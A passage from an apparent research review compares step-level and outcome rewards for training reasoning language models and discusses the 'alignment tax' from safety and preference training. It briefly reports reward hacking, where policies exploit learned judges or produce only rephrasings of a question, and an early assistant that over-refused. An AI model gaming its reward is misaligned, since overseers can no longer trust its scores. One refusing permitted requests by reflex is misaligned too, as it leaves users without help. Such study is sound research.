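Supervised learning offers older evidence that a network can fail at a task it is able to represent. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) trained networks on small black-and-white images, each containing three shapes made of five squares, to decide whether all three shapes were the same, ignoring rotation and size. Most of the standard methods they tried were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

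They then divided the network into two parts. The first examined each of 64 patches of the image, and the second combined the results. The hint was a label for the shape in each patch, which they used to train the first part by itself. The table gives the percentage of errors on new images:

| Training images | With hints | Same structure, no hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7 | 48.6 |
| 40,000 | 3.1 | 36.0 |
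| 80,000 | 0.01 | 12.4 |

A larger network without hints reached 6.7 percent. Gülçehre and Bengio concluded that the main difficulty was optimisation, since good weights existed but training from the final answer seldom found them.

Later work supports that diagnosis but suggests the hints are less necessary. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, reached 1 percent error on the 80,000 images without hints and with 98.5 percent fewer weights. They relied on general improvements, including the Adam optimiser and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) also reports that a two-shape version needs no special curriculum if training changes the network's internal features enough.

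The bitter-lesson version of the claim predicts this, since better general methods replaced a hand-designed label. Allchin's comparison of A2C with PPO also supports that version on the easy counters, but on the larger ones the label still helped the stronger method considerably.

### A proof that intermediate labels can be essential

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that intermediate labels can make a task learnable when no efficient algorithm could learn it from final answers alone. For some tasks, a better optimiser may therefore never be enough without such labels.

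The main example is a harder form of parity. The input is d random bits, and the network must determine whether a fixed but unknown half of the positions contains an odd or even number of 1s. A network that has identified all but one of the relevant positions is still right only half the time, because the missing bit flips the answer at random. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about how close the network is to the solution.

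The intermediate labels give the parity of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on. With 32 input bits, 16 of them relevant, there are 8 pairs, 4 groups of four, 2 groups of eight and the final answer. Each label depends on only two earlier values, so each step is easy to learn.

The positive half of the proof assumes that the task breaks down into a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size, and that each step depends on only a fixed number of earlier values. The network is a simple recurrent one that must be sufficiently wide, and only its recurrent weights are trained. It outputs the intermediate results in sequence. During training it reads the correct earlier results as input, and afterwards it reads its own. Wies and colleagues show that the final error is then at most the sum of the errors at each step, so 50 steps with an error rate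 of 0.1 percent each give a final error of at most 5 percent.

Under these conditions, the number of training updates needed grows only polynomially with d. Without the labels, it grows exponentially, but for this parity task Wies and colleagues show this only for full gradient descent, which computes each update from all possible inputs. They note that stochastic gradient descent, which uses samples, can learn parities efficiently from a specially constructed starting point.

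The general theorem covers every function computable in polynomial time, because the computation breaks down into simple logic gates whose outputs can serve as labels. The claim that some of these functions are unlearnable without such labels rests on standard assumptions in cryptography or complexity theory. However, anyone who could label every gate would already have a program that solves the task.

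In one experiment, transformers the size of the language model BERT-base easily learned the 32-bit task with labels, but without them had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps.

The obstacle is mainly computation rather than a lack of information. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) studied how many examples a learner with unlimited computation needs. For step-by-step rules of limited complexity, the number does not grow with the length of the chain if the examples include every step, and grows at most in proportion to the length if they include only the final answer. So final answers can contain enough information to identify the rule even when finding it would take exponentially long.

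These proofs do not apply directly to Allchin's state loss. Wies and colleagues' network writes down each result and uses it in the next step, but Allchin's agent does not use its state predictions as input. The loss affects the agent only by shaping its features.

Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few intermediate labels would be enough. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a related question, how many training examples need to include steps. They trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits, using sequences that showed the running parity after each bit only a quarter of the time. Imitating these sequences left the models at chance accuracy, because they usually gave a short answer and guessed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers then quickly raised accuracy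 to 100 percent. The reward made the models write out the steps more often, because they were right far more often when they did.

### Where state labels are available

Allchin's networks are small and the designed tasks have at most 11 states, so the results may not carry over to larger models. In a preliminary test, Allchin fine-tuned language models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights to predict the state in counters with three, five and seven states. Over 8 steps, the models recovered about half or more of the achievable accuracy above chance. Over 24 steps, they recovered only 13 to 25 percent, and the largest model did about as well as the smallest. Each figure comes from a single run.

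Tasks that require exact counting may also be uncommon in practice. Allchin reconstructed automata from seven records of real processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing, and agents learned all of them from reward alone. A barcode checksum was much harder, with a probe gap of only +0.03 for PPO.

Labels are easiest to get from a simulator, which already tracks the true state. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) trains a camera-based agent's world model to reconstruct 24 numbers describing that state instead of the whole image. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, tested a similar change to DreamerV3 in several families of simulated tasks. Predicting information available only in training made the agent learn faster or score higher in many environments, but it lowered performance in some. They warn that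 the extra information may include details that are hard to predict and of little use for the task. Jaderberg and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the failure of image reconstruction.

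## Step-level feedback for language models that reason

Wies and colleagues proved that labels for intermediate results can make a task learnable when final answers are not enough. Language models that reason write their intermediate results as text, so a person or a program can check and reward each step. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these step rewards produce better models than checking only the final answer.

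### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token or line. If the question has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it and return a reward of 1 or 0. For programming problems, the program can run the model's code on test cases. The reward is sparse because it arrives only once, sometimes after thousands of tokens.

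*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a well-known system trained this way. Its algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the average of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. Training makes every token of a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

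When all 16 rewards are the same, no response stands out, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question 1 percent of the time gets all 16 answers wrong in 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85 percent of groups, and one that solves it 99 percent of the time gets all 16 right equally often. A model therefore learns the most from outcome rewards on questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

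### How a step score enters the update

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step of the reasoning. The step scores usually come from a process reward model, a second language model trained for this purpose. An outcome reward model is trained to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer.

If a solution has five steps and goes wrong at the fourth, an outcome reward makes all five less likely, including the three good ones, and correcting this requires many more samples. This is the same credit assignment problem that ownership labels eased in Go. A process reward can make the first three steps more likely and the fourth less likely after a single attempt.

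In the policy update, the step score is an extra term:

Δθ ∝ Σₕ ∇log π(aₕ | sₕ) · [Q(sₕ, aₕ) + α·pₕ]

Here aₕ is step h, sₕ is the text before it, and Q is the model's chance of reaching the right answer after writing that step, estimated from final answers. The step's score is pₕ, and α is the weight on that score. When α = 0, the model learns only from outcomes. A flawed step score can mislead the policy, as a flawed exploration bonus can.

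A process reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates many solutions to a problem, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Because the language model's weights don't change, this method tests how well the reward model evaluates finished solutions, not how useful its scores are for training.

### Early comparisons in mathematics

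*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One model, with 70 billion weights, learned to imitate complete written solutions. Another saw five worked examples and then learned from its own attempts that ended in the right answer. For each test problem, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave the most common answer.

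The model that imitated solutions got 22.3 percent of the answers wrong. The model trained on outcomes did almost as well, getting 23.5 percent wrong, and needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question instead of hundreds.

The two models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with a correct answer, raters found a mistake in 19.8 percent of the outcome-trained model's and 11.4 percent of the imitator's. One faulty solution calculated that someone uses 6 face masks a day, then doubled this for two days because "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed, though, and the plausible ranges for the two models overlap (7.9 to 31.7 percent and 4.8 to 18.0 percent).

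Step feedback counts as an added signal here if only the model's final answer matters, because sound reasoning is then just a way to reach that answer. But a tutor that justifies right answers with nonsense has failed, so for a tutor the demand for sound steps is a behavioural constraint.

Uesato and colleagues also compared three rewards in further training of the imitator. The first was the final-answer check. The second came from an outcome reward model, and the third from a process reward model that learned from 9,856 human step labels. The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers:

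| Further training | Single answer | Most common of 96 | Weighted by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| Final-answer check | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| Outcome reward model | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| Process reward model | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

Both reward models beat the plain check, but human step labels brought no clear gain over outcome labels. The outcome reward model seems to have learned to judge steps even though it was trained only on outcomes. Its predictions after each step agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to the right answer. The process reward model also had far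 less data, with labels for 1,560 solutions, while the outcome reward model had 96 solutions for each of about 7,000 problems.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems and many more labels. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The process reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. For example, four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2 give a score of 0.16.

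Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. These results all come from best-of-N selection, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

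The two reward models also learned from different solutions, so a smaller experiment varied only the labels. The large process reward model labelled each step of the solutions for one small reward model and gave another only a verdict on each whole solution. A third small model learned from a check of the final answer. In best-of-500 selection, the model trained on step labels did better than the other two at every amount of data, averaged over three random seeds. The model trained on whole-solution verdicts did better than the one trained on final-answer checks, which mark a solution correct even if it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

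The comparison between step labels and whole-solution labels is unusually clean because the same labeler produced both. It shows that finer feedback can train a better judge. But a good judge may still work poorly as a reward, because training pushes the policy toward whatever outputs score well, including those the judge overrates.

### DeepSeek-R1's case against step scores

DeepSeek used outcome rewards to obtain much stronger results than these. It trained R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion weights, without first giving it reasoning to imitate. Each response earned 1 for a correct answer, plus a reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses.

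The researchers had also tried process reward models, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning them. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good, much as the boat agent collected targets instead of finishing the race. The researchers found that process reward models ranked finished responses well, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues, but that their benefit in reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computation.

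This assessment deserves weight because the team was training at scale and had a strong incentive to use whatever worked. But it gives no scores for the failed attempts and doesn't describe how the step scores were designed. The researchers also caution that their failures don't show the approach can't work. The reward hacking they documented in their own training involved a different kind of reward model, which scored general responses for human preference. They used it only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer use risked more reward hacking.

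According to *VeriGate* (2026), policies trained directly on a process reward model's scores can also exploit systematic flaws in that model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids a learned judge by having a program check whether each step satisfies the declared type of the operation it uses. This check is harder to fool, but it can still accept a poor step that has the right type.

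DeepSeek's reason for skipping demonstrations resembles Sutton's argument. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Yet for the final model, R1, they brought demonstrations back. They began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
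| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1444 | 2029 |

The results include large gains in programming and losses on two of the other tests. They are not enough to determine whether demonstrations limit a model, because R1 also had more training and more varied data.

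The success of outcome rewards also depended on the starting model. In DeepSeek's first experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion weights made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more improved substantially. The researchers conclude that the method needs a sufficiently large model, but size can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3 percent on AIME after outcome-only training, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-trained version. A model that already knows some mathematics probably succeeds often enough for GRPO to compare correct answers with incorrect ones.

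### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, had already argued that step scores measured the wrong thing. Earlier automatic scores had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2 percent over outcome reward models. Most were meant to measure whether a step was correct, or how likely the solution was to succeed after it. Setlur and colleagues proposed measuring how much the step changed that likelihood.

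They estimate the change with a second model, called the prover, which tries to finish the solution from the point before the step and from the point after it:

pₕ = (prover's success rate after step h) − (prover's success rate before it)

If the prover succeeds 30 percent of the time before a step and 50 percent after it, the step scores +0.2. Restating the question scores about 0. If the score were the success rate itself, restating the question would score close to 1 with a strong prover, which can solve the problem from there anyway. When Setlur and colleagues trained models with the success rate as the reward, the models learned to produce only rephrasings of the question.

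The progress score is a change in potential, as in the shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues, with the prover's success rate as the potential. Added up from step h to the end of a solution, the scores cancel in the same way:

pₕ + pₕ₊₁ + … + p_H = r − (prover's success rate before step h)

where r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. The last term doesn't depend on which step the model chooses at h, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. If the model received this whole sum as credit for each step, progress scores would therefore do no more than enlarge the outcome-only update (though they might make it less noisy).

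Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress. This lets their method teach something different from outcome rewards, but it also removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A step that helps the prover may not help the model. They prove that an update improves the model more when the prover's scores differ widely between steps, provided those scores don't conflict too much with the model's own chances of success.

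The choice of prover therefore matters. If the model serves as its own prover, its scores add nothing new, and the update again equals the outcome-only update apart from its size. A prover that always fails gives every step a score of zero, and so does one that always succeeds. Setlur and colleagues often used a prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 40 percent chance of success and an alternative leaves it with 10 percent:

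| Attempts (K) | After the better step | After the worse step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The difference between the two steps is larger with four attempts than with one, but it almost disappears with 32. K = 4 also worked best in the search tests, where the scores guided the choice of steps without any reinforcement learning.

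Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights on MATH. To avoid running the prover during training, they had a learned verifier predict the progress scores. Training with these scores raised test accuracy by more than 7 percent over training with an outcome reward model, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The speedup counts only training iterations, and leaves out the solutions that the prover had to generate before training began.

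Progress scores also kept the models' solutions more varied. Given 64 or more attempts at a problem, the 2-billion-weight model trained on outcomes was less likely to find a correct solution than the model it started from. The one trained on progress found correct solutions more often, including for problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Outcome rewards penalise every step of a failed solution, whereas progress scores still reward a promising first step, which helps the model explore, much as an exploration bonus does.

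These results partly answer DeepSeek's objection by showing that a learned step score can improve reinforcement learning when it measures the right thing. But the models were far smaller than R1-Zero and started out much weaker at mathematics. It is unclear whether the gain would last over millions of responses, as the policy would have more time to learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

### Step scores from final answers

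The labelling problem may also be easier than DeepSeek's assessment suggests. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes a way to get a score for every token from outcome labels alone. It defines the reward for a complete response y by comparing two language models, one in training and one fixed as a reference:

r(y) = log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)] = Σₜ log [π_φ(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)]

Training adjusts π_φ so that r is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference's is a sum with one term per token. Each term can serve as that token's score. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the score is log 2 ≈ +0.7. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the score is about −1.4.

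Adding automatically generated step labels to the training data did not improve results further. This fits what Uesato and colleagues found, that an outcome reward model can learn to recognise good steps without step labels. In both cases, a model trained on enough final answers seems to get much of the information that step labels would supply.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used these scores for reinforcement learning in a method called PRIME. It keeps training the reward model on the policy's latest responses and their outcomes, so the reward model may correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit. PRIME improved the average score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, first trained by imitation, by 15.1 percent on reasoning benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Eurus 2 7B PRIME* page gives averages of 32.2 before reinforcement learning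 and 48.9 after it.

These gains include everything that reinforcement learning contributed, so they don't show how much came from the token scores. In a later table in *EchoRL* (2026), a PRIME model averaged 40.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, while three models trained on outcomes averaged 37.4, 41.0 and 44.5. Denser rewards show no obvious advantage there, but the models were trained on different sets of about 24,000 to 150,000 questions, so the table can't isolate the effect of the reward either.

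*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning from outcomes, such as final answers, is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data cover the relevant kinds of solution well enough. The paper argues that if step rewards do better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness of the learning algorithm rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

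It also proves that when a verifier is available, or the learner can complete solutions from any point, the progress score of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. The cancelling sum above suggests why, since any prover's progress scores over a complete solution add up to the outcome minus a constant. Provers that agree on which complete solutions are best can still differ in how quickly a model learns from their scores, which is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' finding that some provers helped far more than others.

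The theorem allows large practical differences, because a factor of H², though polynomial, is 2,500 for a 50-step solution. The result also concerns data, not computation, so it is compatible with Wies and colleagues' proof.

### Density and stronger teachers

The densest feedback for a language model is a target for every token, which it can get from another model. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's output. DeepSeek had R1 write 800,000 training samples and trained smaller models to imitate them, with no reinforcement learning. It compared one such student with a model that started from the same family of 32-billion-weight models and had more than 10,000 steps of outcome-only training:

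| Benchmark | Outcome rewards only | Imitating R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The student did better on every test and needed far less computation, but we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from having dense targets. The student received a target for every token, and those targets came from a much larger model that had already learned to solve such problems. Equally dense targets from a weak teacher would presumably have helped much less. R1's own ability also came largely from outcome rewards, so the comparison is little evidence against using them to train the strongest models.

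In DeepSeek's version the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. It therefore gets little practice at recovering from mistakes that it makes but the teacher doesn't. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response and the teacher score each token:

pₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ)

Both probabilities depend on the question and on what the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is log(0.01/0.5) ≈ −3.9, a strong signal that the response went wrong at that token. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is about +0.6. The teacher only has to evaluate text the student has already written, and a thousand-token response yields a thousand scores, compared with one from an outcome reward.

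The average score can't rise above zero, and it reaches zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. A student trained on this score alone therefore learns to copy its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. Setlur and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast their method with distillation, which usually can't make a student better than its teacher.

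Self-distillation from feedback removes the need for a larger teacher by using the same model as both teacher and student. As teacher, the model also has feedback in its prompt that works like a privileged label, such as the error message from a failed program or a correct solution. It then scores the tokens it generated without this feedback. A comparison with outcome-only training would still mix two effects, because an error message contains more information than a reward of 0 and is also spread over more tokens.

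The cleanest evidence that denser feedback helps by itself comes from experiments that hold the teacher fixed or use a weak one. Lightman and colleagues used the same judge for step labels and whole-solution verdicts, though they tested the feedback only for selecting solutions. Setlur and colleagues used weak teachers, called provers, and the best one for their 9-billion-weight model had only 2 billion weights. The model being trained overtook both available provers within a few updates and kept improving in accuracy, so the advantage over outcome rewards can't have come from copying a more capable model.

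### EchoRL and the weight of an auxiliary loss

*EchoRL* adds dense targets without a teacher. It deals with groups in which every response is right, which become common as a model improves. If a model solves a question 90 percent of the time, every response is right in 43 percent of groups of eight, and those groups give GRPO no training signal.

EchoRL divides the correct responses into steps and finds the step where the model was least certain, measured by the average entropy of its token predictions. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The method keeps the response containing that step, cuts it off at the end of the step, and trains the model to make this excerpt more likely:

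L = L_GRPO + λ·L_echo, with L_echo = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(eₜ)

Here e₁ to e_T are the tokens of the excerpt. Other successful responses may have followed a routine method, so the excerpt is meant to reinforce a difficult decision that turned out well.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the auxiliary loss raised GRPO's average from 44.5 to 47.0 on six mathematics benchmarks and from 55.6 to 58.4 on three benchmarks of other kinds. Over three runs, the mathematics average was 44.6 without the loss and 46.8 with it, with confidence intervals of less than half a point. Accuracy rose from 16.4 to 22.3 percent on AIME 2025 but fell from 39.9 to 37.4 percent on GPQA Diamond.

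These gains came with λ = 0.001. At 0.1 and above, the auxiliary loss overpowered the reward and lowered final performance. Even a weight as small as 0.001 can matter when all the responses in a group are right, because GRPO's own signal is then zero. The size of λ also means little without knowing the scale of the two losses; SPR, for example, used a weight of 2.

The choice of target also mattered when the weight was fixed. When the researchers replaced the excerpt with the successful response the model had been most certain about, the mathematics average fell to 42.9, below plain GRPO. Training on a whole uncertain response raised it only to 45.2. Training the model to repeat what it already does confidently may narrow its behaviour further. The entropy of the model's reasoning collapsed during training with plain GRPO but stayed considerably higher with EchoRL.

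The effect of timing suggests the same mechanism. GRPO averaged 44.6 when the auxiliary loss was on only for the first 200 steps, almost exactly its score without the loss. It averaged 46.8 when the loss was on only from step 300 to step 500. The loss helped once the model had enough correct responses to learn from, whereas many hand-designed targets help most at the start of training.

Another way to handle uninformative groups is to discard them and sample other questions. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that does this and makes some other changes, averaged 47.9 on the mathematics benchmarks without an auxiliary loss, which was higher than GRPO with EchoRL. Adding EchoRL raised DAPO's average to 49.9. As with image augmentation and SPR, a simpler change to the training data produced much of the gain, and the auxiliary loss increased it further.

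The paper also reports that larger models benefit more, which would count against the bitter-lesson version of the claim. The evidence that they benefit more is weak. All the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, and most comparisons between sizes also compare different kinds of model. For the two Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics, the gain over GRPO rose from 2.0 points at 1.5 billion weights to 2.5 points at 7 billion, but fell from 6.7 to 5.6 percent as a share of GRPO's score.

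## Safety constraints and preference training that lowered scores

The extra targets and rewards described so far were meant to help an agent with its main task. The strongest evidence that specification reduces capability comes from training with another purpose, such as making a language model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Such training has repeatedly lowered scores on tests of reading, translation and mathematics. The drop in score after training is called the alignment tax, or safety tax.

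A safety or preference requirement can lower a score in three ways. It may forbid something the benchmark rewards, so that even a perfectly trained system loses points. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, may erase skills the model already had. The requirement may also make the training signal less informative, so that the system learns less from the same examples. Better training could in principle preserve old skills or improve the signal, but it can't recover points that depend on forbidden behavior.

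### Constrained agents in Safety Gym

Simulated robots provide the clearest case of forbidden points. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a set of tasks for measuring how well agents respect safety constraints while they learn. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, and it incurs a cost when it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard way to state such problems:

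maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the policy's expected reward, C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost.

Agents trained on reward alone scored highly by taking unsafe actions. The constrained agents took fewer unsafe actions but earned less reward. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot needs 50 steps to reach each goal if it crosses a hazard or 70 if it goes around. With no limit on crossings, it can reach 20 goals. If it may cross only ten times, it can reach 17, and if it may never cross, 14. By the subset argument, better learning cannot close this gap.

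How a limit is enforced can lower the score further. Many systems replace the limit with a fixed penalty and maximise J − λC, where J is the expected reward and C is the quantity being limited. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out that λ sets the trade-off between J and C, not the level of C, so finding an acceptable value often takes several full training runs. If λ is too high, the agent gives up more reward than the limit requires.

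The more recent NormGym experiments suggest how large this extra loss can be. Agents trained on a sparse reward almost always completed the task, but they often failed when penalties were added to that reward. The rules presumably allowed a route to both goals, so most of the loss probably came from the difficulty of learning under penalties.

### InstructGPT and forgotten skills

The best-known early measurement of an alignment tax in language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT. InstructGPT started as GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text, and first learned to imitate answers people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO trained the language model to produce answers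 that the reward model scored highly.

Measured by what people wanted, the model improved greatly. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. But training with PPO alone lowered several scores on public benchmarks. The table shows results for models with 175 billion weights, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
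|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

These losses more likely occurred because InstructGPT's new training rarely exercised the relevant skills than because it forbade certain answers. The training did not require the model to refuse harmful requests, and following the user's instructions does not rule out translating well.

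The last column supports this explanation. To produce it, Ouyang and colleagues mixed the original kind of training back in and maximised

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(x′)]

The first part of the objective uses customers' prompts x and the model's responses y. It contains the reward r and a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from π₀, the model before PPO. The second part, weighted by γ, rewards the model for giving a high probability to x′, text from GPT-3's original training data. With γ = 0, the objective is PPO alone. InstructGPT used γ = 27.8.

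The pretraining term is an added objective with its own weight, much like an auxiliary loss. It removed most of the drop in scores without greatly changing how people rated the answers, but it doubled the training time. Some scores remained lower than GPT-3's, including on SQuADv2 when the prompt contained no worked examples (59.9 against 64.3).

Holding the model closer to its old behaviour did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, in a model with 1.3 billion weights. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the β penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covers a much wider range of skills. Among later remedies, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* singles out model merging, which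 combines the weights of different versions of a model, but reports that a slight loss remained.

### Smaller costs in larger models

At about the same time, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that aligning large models reduced their performance little or not at all. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had already reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not compromise large models' performance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then trained models of many sizes on people's judgements of which responses were more helpful and which more harmful.

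After training on feedback, the smaller models scored lower on a wide range of language tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and as well as before when it contained some. Small models also got worse at programming and large ones got better, even though the feedback included little code.

The reward models also showed the pattern that the capacity version of the claim predicts. They learned from a combined loss, L_helpful + λ·L_harmless. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million weights but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues expect that forgetting also plays a part, because larger models are much less prone to lose old skills during fine-tuning. They further suggest that the data may have suited large models better, because the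 largest models had generated the responses people judged.

Bai and colleagues also describe a poor training signal. For the harmlessness data, people chose the more harmful of two responses. From this data the model could learn what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the person's mind. Simply refusing was easy to learn and scored very well. An early version of the model was therefore on course to become very hard to misuse but not very helpful. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

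### The safety tax on reasoning models

More recent measurements concern language models trained to reason. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning written by another model. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions to which the model gave a harmful answer:

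| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Fine-tuning with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by 31 points, to below the model's score before it learned to reason. The fine-tuning took ten minutes on eight processors.

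Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But the tests consist of ordinary science and mathematics questions, so a model could refuse every harmful request without losing any points. A more plausible cause of the lower scores is that the safety training examples were all harmful questions. In DirectRefusal, they also all came with the same brief reasoning, so the model may have learned to reason briefly about everything.

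Another model in the study lost accuracy without becoming safer. Fine-tuning LIMO-32B on SafeChain lowered its accuracy on GPQA from 49.5 to 41.4 percent, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. If the loss of reasoning were simply a result of making the model safer, the rate of harmful answers should have fallen. The study also did not fine-tune the same models on 1,000 harmless examples in an equally unfamiliar style, which would have been a useful control.

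### How much of the tax later methods removed

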